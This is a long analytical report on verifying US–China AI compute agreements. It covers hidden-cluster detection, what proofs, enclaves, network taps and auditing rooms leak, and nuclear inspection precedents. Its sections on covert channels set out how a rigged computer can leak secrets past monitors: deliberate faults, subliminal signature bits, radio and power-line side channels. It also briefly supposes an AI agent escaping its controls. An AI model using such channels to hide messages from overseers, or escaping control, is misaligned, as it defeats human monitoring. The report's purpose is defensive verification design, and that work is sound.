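| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared jobs | Chip tracking or locked server cases | Needs new devices and analysis methods |
| Power meters and other sensors | Work that doesn't add up to capacity | Chip tracking or locked server cases | Needs research and possibly millions of sensors |
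| Whistleblowers | Staff report hidden jobs | Builders, suppliers and staff report hidden sites | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Inconsistent answers | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spying on people and networks | The same | Already exists, but others can't easily check its findings |

Chips or server cases that lock unless their permission to operate is regularly renewed could make a hidden site useless even if nobody found it. Whoever grants that permission could also shut down a rival's computing, so several parties would have to approve each decision. Existing chips probably aren't secure enough to enforce such a lock themselves. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

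The layers can strengthen one another. If three of them each have an even chance of missing a hidden cluster, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it only one time in eight. Defeating a sensor also takes engineers, who then become potential informants. But a government with an effective secret police might both silence whistleblowers and prepare interviewees, so the human layers could fail together.

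Whistleblowing and interviews could give some assurance with little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Even the finished system is designed to detect the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months, and smaller uses could fall within the margin of error. The 100-GPU run is far below that scale, although chip records and network taps might catch some smaller violations.

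Covering such small runs would also extend the agreement to consumer hardware. According to Baker and colleagues, 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of about 33 H100s. About 300 gaming GPUs, which anyone can buy in shops, could therefore replace the 100 GPUs in the example.

### The price of completeness

The verifier has to see more to make the accounting more complete. It needs inspectors or cameras in the computer halls to count chips, and building plans and visits during construction to rule out hidden rooms. A few meters can measure the power used by a whole data centre, but the total includes cooling and other equipment, which makes the chips' share harder to determine. Measuring the power of individual chips may require changes to every server. Cankaya's design also requires continuous monitoring of who enters, which devices they touch, and whether the servers emit suspicious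 radio signals or sounds.

Checks that ignore content remove part of the secrecy objection. A prover could let a rival measure its power, fill its spare memory and limit its cables without revealing any weights, prompts or code. A state that mainly fears inspectors will copy its best model could reasonably accept these checks.

The monitored party would still disclose how many chips it has and how heavily it uses them, and the verifier may learn more than the meters are meant to reveal. Rahman and Tajdari cite researchers who worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Low-resolution readings would reveal less but would also make the accounting less precise.

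What the chips were running also becomes an issue when the numbers don't add up. If 3% of a data centre's capacity is unexplained, the prover may say that its software ran badly that month. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to such ambiguous findings: the verifier can ask for clarification, inspect the site more closely, demand more revealing tests or insist that the chips stop while it investigates. Their most intrusive tests would let the verifier read the prover's code. If the limit on training were low, ordinary variation would often trigger such disputes.

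Military data centres make the conflict worse. If an agreement exempts them, their chips become the largest gap in the accounting. A thousand such chips could perform about 8.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, more than eight times the draft treaty's limit. If the agreement includes military data centres, each country has to let a rival's instruments into some of its most secret buildings.

How much access the verifier needs depends largely on where the limit is set. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 11,600 GPUs at peak speed. For a state with 100,000 GPUs, that is 12% of the total. Meters at declared sites would have a fair chance of detecting use on that scale, and the state would find it difficult to buy, power and staff that many GPUs secretly elsewhere. For a state with a million GPUs, the same run takes close to 1% of the total, and the accounting would have to be as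 precise as in the first example. A run of 10^24 operations over the same period takes only about 116 GPUs, so to rule one out, a verifier would have to enter many more buildings and measure everything in them more closely.

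## What each method still reveals to the other side

Power meters and chip counts show a rival how much computing capacity a state has and how heavily that capacity is used, even before anyone checks individual jobs. Checking the jobs reveals other information, some of it intentionally, because a verifier has to learn something to verify anything. But a rival can also learn from details that nobody meant to share, such as the number of hashes or the timing of a message.

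### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement it proves, and earlier systems such as ZKML and zkLLM build the model's structure into that statement. Cankaya notes that this reveals details such as the number of layers and attention heads. A developer whose advantage lies in an unusual design might care more about keeping that design secret than about protecting one set of weights.

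Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep the model's design in a private specification, except for its number of layers and approximate scale. But their appendix lists more public information, including the length and schedule of the training run, the size of each proof, the positions the verifier sampled and the result. Developers often find a good training schedule by experiment, so a rival might value it.

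The proof of a compute cap may reveal the batch size too. Each step's proof carries a public running total of operations, and a verifier who sees the totals for two consecutive steps can subtract one from the other. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. If the total rises by 4 × 10^19 and the verifier guesses that the model has 405 billion weights, the batch is

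4 × 10^19 ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 16 million tokens

The prover could probably prevent this by keeping the total hidden and proving only that it is below the cap.

A rival might also try to guess the specification by hashing many plausible ones and checking each result against the published hash. The random seeds in the specification would make this infeasible if they are long enough and stay secret.

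Cankaya describes another method for hiding a model's design, by Guo, Qu, Guo and Zhang. The prover commits to the architecture instead of publishing it, and the verifier learns only its approximate scale. However, they built the method for convolutional networks, which mostly process images. Cankaya still considers it an open problem to build one proof that is efficient, hides the design and matches the exact rounding of AI chips.

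Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim the training protocol's privacy guarantee only for proofs made one after another within a single audit session. A treaty covering dozens of data centres might need many proofs to run at once with a shared setup, which their claim doesn't cover. They also leave open what happens if someone breaks into the network tap. Nobody has shown an attack that exploits these gaps in the security argument.

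### Confidential computing

An attested log is designed to disclose more. In the earlier example of a company in Texas, the Chinese verifier couldn't read any prompts, but it could see demand rise and fall, and a new hash whenever the company updated its model. If the verifier knew roughly how many weights the model had, it could convert the logged computing into tokens and estimate the company's sales. Logging only daily totals would hide the hourly pattern, but the totals would be harder to compare with power readings.

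TEEs also leak information to whoever operates the machine. Encryption hides a text but usually not its length. If a service sends each token as soon as it is ready, the packet sizes hint at word lengths, and the gaps between packets show how long the model took to produce each one. Performance counters, which record events such as instructions and memory accesses, can reveal more if the operator can read them. For example, a mixture-of-experts model sends different texts through different parts of the network, so its memory use might hint at a prompt's subject.

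Whether this matters depends on who runs the machine. A state that runs its own data centre already has its own models but might learn something about the verifier's secret test questions. Under Harack and colleagues' plan, the prover would have to worry about the staff of the neutral data centre. Engineers can reduce these leaks by padding messages to a standard length, sending them at fixed intervals and switching off the counters.

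### Network taps

The hashes from a network tap don't reveal the content of the traffic, but a verifier can count them. At one hash for every 150 tokens, as in the earlier example, a group of 256 H100s producing 385,000 tokens a second would generate about 2,600 hashes a second. If the rate fell to 1,300 at night, the verifier would know demand had halved. A group training a model would send out much less text, so the verifier could probably recognise training too.

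The prover can delay the hashes and release them in batches or at random moments. This hides short-term changes but not the total over a day. To hide the total, the prover would also have to add dummy traffic whenever real demand fell. Delays also create a problem for the verifier, because Cankaya wants the evidence to link each piece of work to the time it ran.

The prover can label the hashes, for example as answers to prompts or as file downloads. These labels help the verifier pick useful samples, but they also show what kinds of traffic the data centre handles.

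### Cleaning the auditing room's output

The auditing room is riskier for the prover because the verifier's computer handles secrets there. These include weights, prompts and the details needed for an exact rerun, such as how the operator divides a model between chips.

Once the room's computers agree on a verdict, the prover's relay cleans it the same way it cleans the hashes from the taps. The verdict's fixed format leaves no spare digits that could hide information. The relay also chooses when to send the verdict, so the verifier's computer can't pass information to the verifier through deliberate delays.

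A malicious computer could still leak information by making deliberate mistakes. Suppose the verifier wants to know whether a secret model is a mixture of experts. The verifier could program its computer to give a wrong result on the next check if the answer is yes. The computers' results would then differ, no verdict would be released, and the verifier would infer that the answer is yes. Cankaya estimates that each deliberate fault can leak one bit, and proposes that the parties agree on a limit beyond which they would investigate.

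That limit may have to be very low, because the computer can also choose which check to spoil. If it spoils one of 3,000 checks, its choice conveys about 11.6 bits. With ten faults, the number of possible patterns is the number of ways to choose 10 checks from 3,000, which conveys

log₂ C(3000, 10) ≈ 94 bits

This is enough to encode about a dozen letters. The room could reduce the leak by reporting only the total number of failures after all 3,000 checks. If the limit is ten failures, the count can take 11 values and conveys at most about 3.5 bits. But the verifier would no longer know which records had passed.

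### Signals that bypass the cables

Computers can also send information through radio waves, sound or a building's power supply. Cankaya surveyed such side channels in a three-week project for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) gives these figures:

| Channel | Reported or estimated speed, in bits a second | Main defence |
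|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 300,000 at very close range, 100,000 through 15 cm of concrete | Metal enclosures and jamming |
| Ultrasound through air | 800,000 over 0.7 metres, 180,000 over 6 metres | Metal sheets and searches for hidden transmitters |
| Vibrations through solid steel | 17 million through about 6 cm | Air gaps and vibration-damping supports |
| Power cables | 1,000 using software alone, millions with a hidden modem | Filters and jamming |
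| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands | Grounded water tanks |

Most of the faster channels need special hardware, which inspectors might find. But software alone can send signals through ordinary memory chips or by varying how much power a processor uses.

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum speed of any such channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum speed in bits a second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Suppose a filter on a power cable still lets through a band 10,000 hertz wide. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the cable can carry up to 10,000 bits a second. If a jammer makes the noise 1,000 times stronger than the signal, the maximum falls to about 14 bits a second.

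The verifier can also listen for hidden signals while it jams them. Because it knows what noise it is producing, it can subtract most of that noise from its sensor readings, which the prover can't do. MIRI cites ordinary radios that suppressed their own jamming noise by 39 decibels, a factor of about 8,000.

The prover may not want such a jammer in its building, though, because noise that only the verifier can predict could carry a message that only the verifier can read. A metal enclosure around the monitored servers would keep most of the noise in, but in the auditing room the prover would probably insist on running the jammer itself.

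MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight server racks, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. This excludes guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. The estimate depends on the uncertain price of mass-produced power filters. MIRI recommends that states build and attack a prototype before they trust the design.

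### How much leakage is acceptable

MIRI would accept a leak of a few thousand bits a second from the monitored servers. The defences are meant to stop the prover from running secret jobs without the taps noticing, and the prover already owns any data it smuggles out. At 5,000 bits a second and about 17 bits per token, a hidden user could receive about 290 tokens a second, less than 0.1% of what 256 H100s can produce. Copying a model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, would take more than three years.

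In the auditing room, leaked data could go to the rival. Suppose a hidden channel there carries 1,000 bits a second. The 810 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3.1 405B would take

810 × 10^9 × 8 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 6.5 × 10^9 seconds

to leak, or about 205 years. But suppose the developer's training recipe, including its code, settings and notes, fits into one megabyte. It would leak in 8,000 seconds, just over two hours. A single sentence describing a new idea would take less than a second.

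Protecting the weights therefore doesn't protect the methods used to make them. To keep a one-megabyte recipe from leaking over ten years, the room would have to release no more than about one hidden bit every 40 seconds, roughly 200,000 times less than 5,000 bits a second. Protecting a 100-character sentence for as long would require a limit of less than one bit every four days.

The prover can also limit which secrets an audit involves. Checking an answer the model gave a user requires the model and the prompt, but not the training code. Auditing training is more dangerous because it involves parts of the training method, so a state might accept audits of answers long before it accepts audits of training.

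Each additional auditing room is another place where something could go wrong. Several data centres could share one room, which would be easier to guard closely, but the prover would then have to send its secrets, even if encrypted, outside the buildings where it keeps them.

### What cryptography can't hide

Even a verdict that leaks nothing else reveals the answer to the verifier's question. If the verifier could keep changing the question, a few answers would reveal a lot. Suppose it knows that a training run used between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and can ask whether the total was above any number it chooses. Seven answers would narrow the total to a range about 4% wide. The parties therefore have to agree on the questions in advance.

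The verifier's choice of records can reveal its secrets too. If it keeps asking about one building during one week in March, the prover may suspect that a spy reported something. Choosing records at random avoids this problem but makes no use of the spy's report. The verifier could instead hide requests for a few suspicious records among thousands of random ones.

Guards and inspectors inevitably see things that no proof would disclose, such as which chips the operator uses and how many people work at the site. They can see from the wiring how the operator groups its chips, which may hint at how it trains large models. They also learn the site's security routines, which could help someone break in later. Cankaya warns that a hostile verifier might recruit inspectors or guards, and suggests teams of people with different backgrounds who watch one another.

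An inspector who takes a server to a laboratory can learn even more. MIRI recommends X-raying the server, and sometimes taking it apart completely, to find hidden equipment. Its drives might still hold model weights or users' data, so the operator would want to erase or remove the drives first. The verifier might then reasonably worry that the operator was destroying evidence.

Satellites and public reporting already reveal a lot about the location and size of large data centres. Companies announce major sites, and journalists report on chip purchases and power contracts, so declaring such a site would tell a rival little. Declaring a small cluster or an underground military site might reveal its existence to the rival for the first time. Satellites also can't show the wiring inside a building or the results of an audit.

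Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make a similar argument about a model's scale and number of layers, which they say developers already disclose under the regulations they have in mind. But telling a company's own regulator doesn't necessarily reveal this information to a rival government.

A public AI service can also give away details about its equipment. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) tested 30 combinations of software and Nvidia chips using three small open models. They relied on the same small rounding differences that make exact reruns difficult. When the models always chose the most likely token, 113 prompts were enough to identify the software and type of chip every time from the answers alone. When the models chose tokens with some randomness, the researchers identified the chip correctly in 58 to 78% of cases on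 average, depending on the amount of randomness.

The method requires the attacker to know the model and build copies of the possible systems for comparison. Wimbauer and colleagues consider this infeasible for the private systems of companies such as OpenAI. But a company that serves an openly available model to the public may already be revealing which chips it uses, so disclosing them under a treaty would reveal little more.

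The following table assumes that all the equipment works as designed. A stolen chip key or a successful break-in could reveal much more.

| Method | Intended disclosure | What a rival could still learn | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier zero-knowledge proofs | That the claim is true | The model's design and, for proofs of training, the procedure | Commit to the design instead of publishing it |
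| The 2026 training protocol | That the run followed its plan and stayed under the cap | Number of layers, approximate scale, training schedule and perhaps batch size | Hide the running total and use long secret seeds |
| Confidential computing with attested logs | Which model ran, when and for how much computing | Demand and update dates, plus text lengths and timing for the machine's operator | Report less often, pad messages and disable counters |
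| Network taps | Hashes of the traffic | How much traffic there is and when | Release hashes in batches and add dummy traffic |
| Auditing room | An agreed verdict | Secrets sent through faults, delays or physical signals | Compare outputs, control their timing, limit faults and shield the room |
| Power meters and chip counts | Computing capacity and use | Patterns of activity | Use less detailed readings |
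| Inspectors and guards | That the equipment matches the declaration | Chip types, wiring, staffing and security routines | Use mixed teams and agree on what they may examine |

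## What governments have accepted: nuclear inspections and US–China talks

Governments began looking for ways to inspect secret objects long before they worried about AI. Inspecting nuclear weapons is the closest precedent, because the inspector has to check a weapon whose design the owner wants to keep secret.

### Hidden messages in a missile counter

In 1978, the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without finding out where they were. Giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos instead of 100. *Nuclear Command and Control*, by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, describes how Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, discovered a flaw in the counting method.

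A sealed Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether it detected a missile. Each report needed a digital signature that the Soviets could check and the Americans couldn't forge, according to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998). The reports would pass through an American station on their way to Moscow, so the Americans could confirm that each contained only a yes or a no.

Simmons realised that the signature could carry a second message, and illustrated this with a simple case in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985). The Americans believe the sensor has one secret key, but it has two. Whichever key the sensor uses, the Americans decode the report as "missile" and find nothing wrong with it. The Soviets know both keys and can tell which one the sensor used. If the first key stands for 0 and the second for 1, every report carries one hidden bit.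 Simmons showed that detecting such a covert channel could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo among up to 1,024, and a sensor could send them without extra keys. Many signature methods use a fresh random number for each signature. In *The Newton Channel*, Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues describe how a rigged device could exploit this by trying random numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature match the hidden message. Hiding b bits takes about 2^b attempts, so ten bits take about a thousand, which is trivial for a computer. Forty bits would take about a trillion.

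Experts had already approved the plan when Simmons saw it, according to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018). The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the plan, accepted that the trick worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the system, and Simmons attributed this to its cost, not to the flaw. Some of the history is uncertain because ScienceBlogs relies on an account that Simmons wrote about twenty years later, partly from notes he no longer understood. One reader suspects that he confused the Minuteman with the newer MX missile, though the mathematics is the same for either.

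Because the treaty work was classified, Simmons presented the problem to other researchers in 1983 as a puzzle about two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. Anderson and Petitcolas (1998), in *On The Limits of Steganography*, call this a ruse to get academics to work on treaty verification. It succeeded with Desmedt, who in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* proposed a system that provably has no hidden channel and discussed treaty verification as a use for it. A simpler remedy is a signature method that leaves the device no random number to choose. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway defends against the same kind of attack by making both sides contribute to every random number.

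These remedies protect the content of a message, but a rigged sensor could still signal by answering late or failing at a chosen moment, just as a computer in an AI auditing environment could.

Designers of sensors for a nuclear test ban took other precautions that AI verifiers could copy. They planned to put each seismic sensor in a steel tube and set it in concrete in a borehole, where it would detect attempts to tamper with it. The sensor would create its signing key only after both sides had sealed it. Otherwise, one government could disown an embarrassing report by claiming that a defector had stolen the key and used it to forge the report.

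Each side would also suspect equipment that the other had built. Under a method called cut-and-choose, one side supplies several identical devices and the other dismantles some of them before installing the rest. If the supplier delivers ten and the other side dismantles nine of its choosing, a single rigged device has a one in ten chance of being installed. The method works well for cheap devices like network taps, but less well for a server full of expensive AI chips.

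### Showing only a yes or a no

To find out whether a container holds a nuclear warhead, inspectors can measure the gamma rays coming out of it. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies, so a detailed measurement can identify plutonium, but it can also reveal the mixture of isotopes and give clues about the warhead's construction. An information barrier takes the measurement, analyses it out of sight and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

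Two American laboratories built early versions. Brookhaven's CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) combined a high-resolution detector with a simple computer that had no permanent memory, so the secret measurement would disappear when the power went off. Sandia's TRIS (Trusted Radiation Identification System) compared an object's gamma rays with a stored measurement of a reference warhead.

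The comparison in TRIS is called a template. It can show that two objects are of the same type, but only if the reference is genuine. Inspectors can instead test for a few agreed properties, called attributes. Suppose the rule requires more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, with a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. An object with 4 kilograms and a ratio of 0.06 gets a green light, and so does one with 2.5 kilograms and a ratio of 0.09. The inspector can't tell them apart, which protects the design. But a plain lump of plutonium with the right mass and isotope ratio would also pass.

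The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on attribute tests in the Trilateral Initiative, which began in 1996. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons while the material still had its classified shape. American scientists demonstrated a related system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000. The three parties also drafted a model legal agreement.

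The initiative ended in 2002 without any inspections. The equipment still needed work, but the initiative ended mainly because new leaders in Washington and Moscow had other priorities, and neither government put its material under the planned monitoring. Russian engineers kept working with American laboratories and demonstrated a plutonium-measuring system in the closed city of Sarov in 2009.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, the Norwegians played hosts from an imaginary nuclear-armed country, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium in a warhead. The two countries also designed an information barrier, using simple parts that both could examine.

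Norway's involvement made secrecy a legal requirement as well as a military one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help a country without nuclear weapons build them, so leaking warhead design information to Norway could have breached the treaty. The exercises were research and were not intended for any particular treaty. Britain and Norway later continued this work with the United States and Sweden.

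Governments did accept radiation detectors for simpler tasks. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors used neutron detectors to distinguish a permitted Soviet missile with one warhead from a banned one with three, without opening the canister. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shapes. They could also use neutron detectors to check the host's claim that an object was non-nuclear.

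These detectors needed no elaborate barrier because they measured very little. The AI equivalents would be chip counts, coarse power readings and cabling restrictions, rather than equipment that handles a model's weights.

### Proofs made with neutrons and foil

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads in 2014 that doesn't record the secret measurement at all. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. The pattern of counts would reveal the warhead's structure, so the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count beforehand. It chooses these numbers so that a genuine warhead brings every total to the same value:

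starting count + neutrons that get through = 1,000

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Detector | Secret starting count | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| B | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 620 | 1,120 |
| C | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |

The inspector sees only the totals, which are all about 1,000 for a genuine warhead, whatever its design. The fake lets too many neutrons through to detector B. Neutron counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the total, or about 32 here. The excess of 120 at detector B is almost four times that variation.

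Random variation in the counts could also reveal information, because a count of 700 varies more than a count of 300. The host therefore gives the starting counts the same kind of random variation, so all the totals vary equally.

The host might cheat by loading detector B with 380 instead of 500, which would bring the fake's total back to 1,000. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly assigns one to a genuine reference warhead and the other to the object under test. If the set prepared for the fake ends up behind the genuine warhead, detector B shows 880. A cheating host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a one in a thousand chance over ten rounds.

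The 2014 work was a computer simulation. Two years later, Glaser, Goldston and colleagues tested the idea on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they needed no electronics to count the neutrons. The equipment detected changes in the pattern, but metal cubes are much easier to inspect than a warhead.

R. Scott Kemp and colleagues at MIT proposed another method in 2016, called physical encryption. They send high-energy photons through the warhead and then into a metal foil whose composition only the host knows. Certain isotopes absorb photons of particular energies, so the signal from the foil depends on both the warhead and the foil. In much simplified form,

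signal = foil × warhead

A signal of 24 could come from a foil of 60 and a warhead of 0.4, or a foil of 80 and a warhead of 0.3, and the inspector can't tell which. But another genuine warhead should also give 24 with the same foil. If that foil is 60, a fake with a value of 0.35 would give 21. In an experiment published in 2018, MIT researchers used this method to distinguish stand-ins containing uranium from fakes containing lead.

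Both methods still need a genuine reference warhead, which inspectors might get by choosing one at random from a deployed missile. No treaty has included either method, and the published experiments used only stand-ins for warheads.

### Why the electronics remain a problem

Kemp and colleagues wanted protection that didn't depend on electronics or software, because no accepted method can prove that an electronic system is free of vulnerabilities. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small program or circuit follows its design, but such a proof doesn't rule out changes made in the factory or afterwards.

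Inspections make this harder. Once an information barrier has measured a real warhead, the host may refuse to let the inspectors take the device away, because it might still contain secrets. If the inspectors examine the device in private beforehand, the host will worry that they have added something to it. Joint design and random selection among identical copies reduce these fears but do not remove them.

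One response is to use very old electronics. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Glaser described an information barrier built around the 6502, the processor in the Apple II home computer. The chip's designers in the 1970s had no reason to hide a way to cheat in future warhead inspections, and old chips are easy to buy from many sources. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors, while an H100 has more than 20 million times as many, so inspectors can realistically compare the older chip with its published design.

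A 6502 processor can analyse a few seconds of gamma-ray data, but it can't run a modern language model. Cankaya's design partly avoids this limit by having a simple device check a fast chip's answers. The whole auditing environment would still need far more electronics than any warhead inspection has used. But AI verification could borrow the physicists' general approach of masking the secret before it reaches equipment that both sides have to trust, which zero-knowledge proofs do with mathematics.

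### How the cases compare with AI

AI is in some ways easier to verify than a warhead. A developer can commit to a file by publishing its hash, which is impossible with a physical object like a warhead. The parties can also record an AI model's hash when they approve it, which solves the problem of the reference object. Verifiers can repeat a computation many times without transporting anything dangerous, and they lose nothing by deleting a faulty copy.

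A small leak also matters less for a model's weights than for a missile, since ten bits of information would have revealed where the missile was hidden. Training methods, though, still need the old standard of almost no leakage.

Other differences make nuclear inspection easier. A warhead's design may stay the same for decades, whereas an AI developer can change its models every few weeks. A warhead inspection produces a handful of results, while a large data centre processes millions of requests. Private companies also own most of the computers used for AI, so there are commercial secrets to protect as well as the state's military ones.

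Undeclared objects are a problem for both nuclear and AI agreements. A warhead fits into a truck, so US–Soviet treaties mainly counted missiles, bombers and submarines, which are harder to hide. An AI agreement could start with the largest data centres. But small clusters can do useful AI research, whereas a hidden warhead is of limited use without a missile or an aircraft to deliver it.

The reasons these systems stayed out of treaties differ:

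| System | Most realistic test | Main reason it isn't in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors in missile silos | None; the United States dropped the plan | Cost, by Simmons's account |
| Trilateral Initiative | Measurements of plutonium | Governments lost interest |
| British–Norwegian barrier | Exercises with a stand-in for a warhead | It was a research project |
| Neutron comparison | Metal cubes | No treaty requires it, and it is still experimental |
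| Physical encryption | Uranium and lead stand-ins | No treaty requires it, and it is still experimental |

Technology alone doesn't explain any of these outcomes. The Trilateral Initiative is the most informative case, because governments had a specific purpose, money and a draft agreement. Their specialists agreed on enough to build equipment and demonstrate it to each other, which weakens the claim that secretive states would never consider such a tool. But the governments stopped before they had to let international inspectors rely on it at a real weapons site. Supporters can argue that politics ended a promising technical project, while sceptics can reply that governments have had decades to put an information barrier into a treaty and never have.

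Both readings fit the evidence, because no pair of rivals has wanted a treaty that depended on one of these systems and then rejected the system after thorough testing. The precedent therefore leaves the main question open for AI, although it suggests that states will start with measurements too crude to reveal many secrets.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China made their first notable commitment on military AI in 2024. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) reports that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not provide for inspections. RealClearWire's opinion article *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) argues that President Trump should put the commitment in writing and make it verifiable, with the rigour that arms negotiators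 once applied to warheads. It adds that 35 countries signed a declaration on military AI at an international summit in Spain in February 2026, but the United States and China did not.

Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the meeting with making the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents.

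*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official statements side by side, and they are almost identical. The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese version calls it AI. Neither passage mentions inspections, verification or limits on development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi, by contrast, talked about keeping AI under human control.

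The White House gave no starting date for the incident channel and didn't specify which incidents would count or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. He thinks both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side.

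A channel like this relies on each government to report honestly, so it isn't verification. It still raises the secrecy objection on a smaller scale. If Washington warned Beijing that an American AI agent had escaped its controls, Beijing might learn what the agent could do and which safeguard had failed. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

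US senators disagree about even this much contact, for reasons that don't depend on whether verification technology works. Semafor quotes Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, who doubts that China is a trustworthy partner and thinks such a channel would probably involve theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican, supports talks because he thinks the two leading countries need to discuss international rules.

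In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, reports that he also expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Bessent didn't propose it, but the two sides could use joint testing to practice with verification tools. For example, they could repeat the experiments with secret test questions in TEEs on a model that is already public, so that a failure would expose little.

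The two governments also reached an understanding in November on human control of military decisions, but they published no way to check it. Checking would be difficult even with good technology, because an inspector would need to know how orders reach weapons, which software advises commanders and whether a person can overrule it in practice. A chip could attest that a program asks for human approval, but not that the officer has time to think before giving it. The evidence would also expose some of the most secret parts of a country's command system, which is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

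Meanwhile, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks China won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith without such pressure. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends a narrow dialogue combined with the strongest possible export controls. At a later event covered by VOA, he said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

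Such pressure might make an agreement more attractive to China, but it also makes it harder for the two sides to agree on equipment. The dispute over the H20 had already given Chinese officials reason to suspect American chips, and tighter controls give them another reason to rely on their own. A system that lets each side use its own chips would become more valuable, because one that needs chips trusted by both would be less practical.

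### Official support for verification tools

In a July 2026 open letter, staff at AI companies also asked for such tools, to help pace the development of AI. Their support matters because a verification system would need the cooperation of the engineers who run the data centres, and could benefit if they were willing to report violations. The letter doesn't commit their companies or governments, however.

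The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, mainly to keep them from reaching China and other countries of concern. The same technology could help a treaty verifier keep a register of chips. But a feature that one country imposes on its exports is very different from equipment that two countries design and inspect together, and China has objected to American proposals to track chips.

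There is no public sign that either government is funding equipment to verify an AI agreement with the other, though some work may be secret, as Simmons's was. Published designs come mostly from universities, non-profits and small companies, which can build prototypes but can't arrange for American and Chinese intelligence agencies to take the same device apart.

Governments paid for much of this work in the nuclear case. Sandia and Brookhaven, both US government laboratories, developed TRIS and CIVET before any treaty required them. American and Russian laboratories could demonstrate equipment to each other during the Trilateral Initiative because their governments had authorised it. The United States and China could make a similar start on AI at little cost by assigning specialists to examine a fibre splitter or a network tap, using invented data, and leaving limits on AI to later negotiations.
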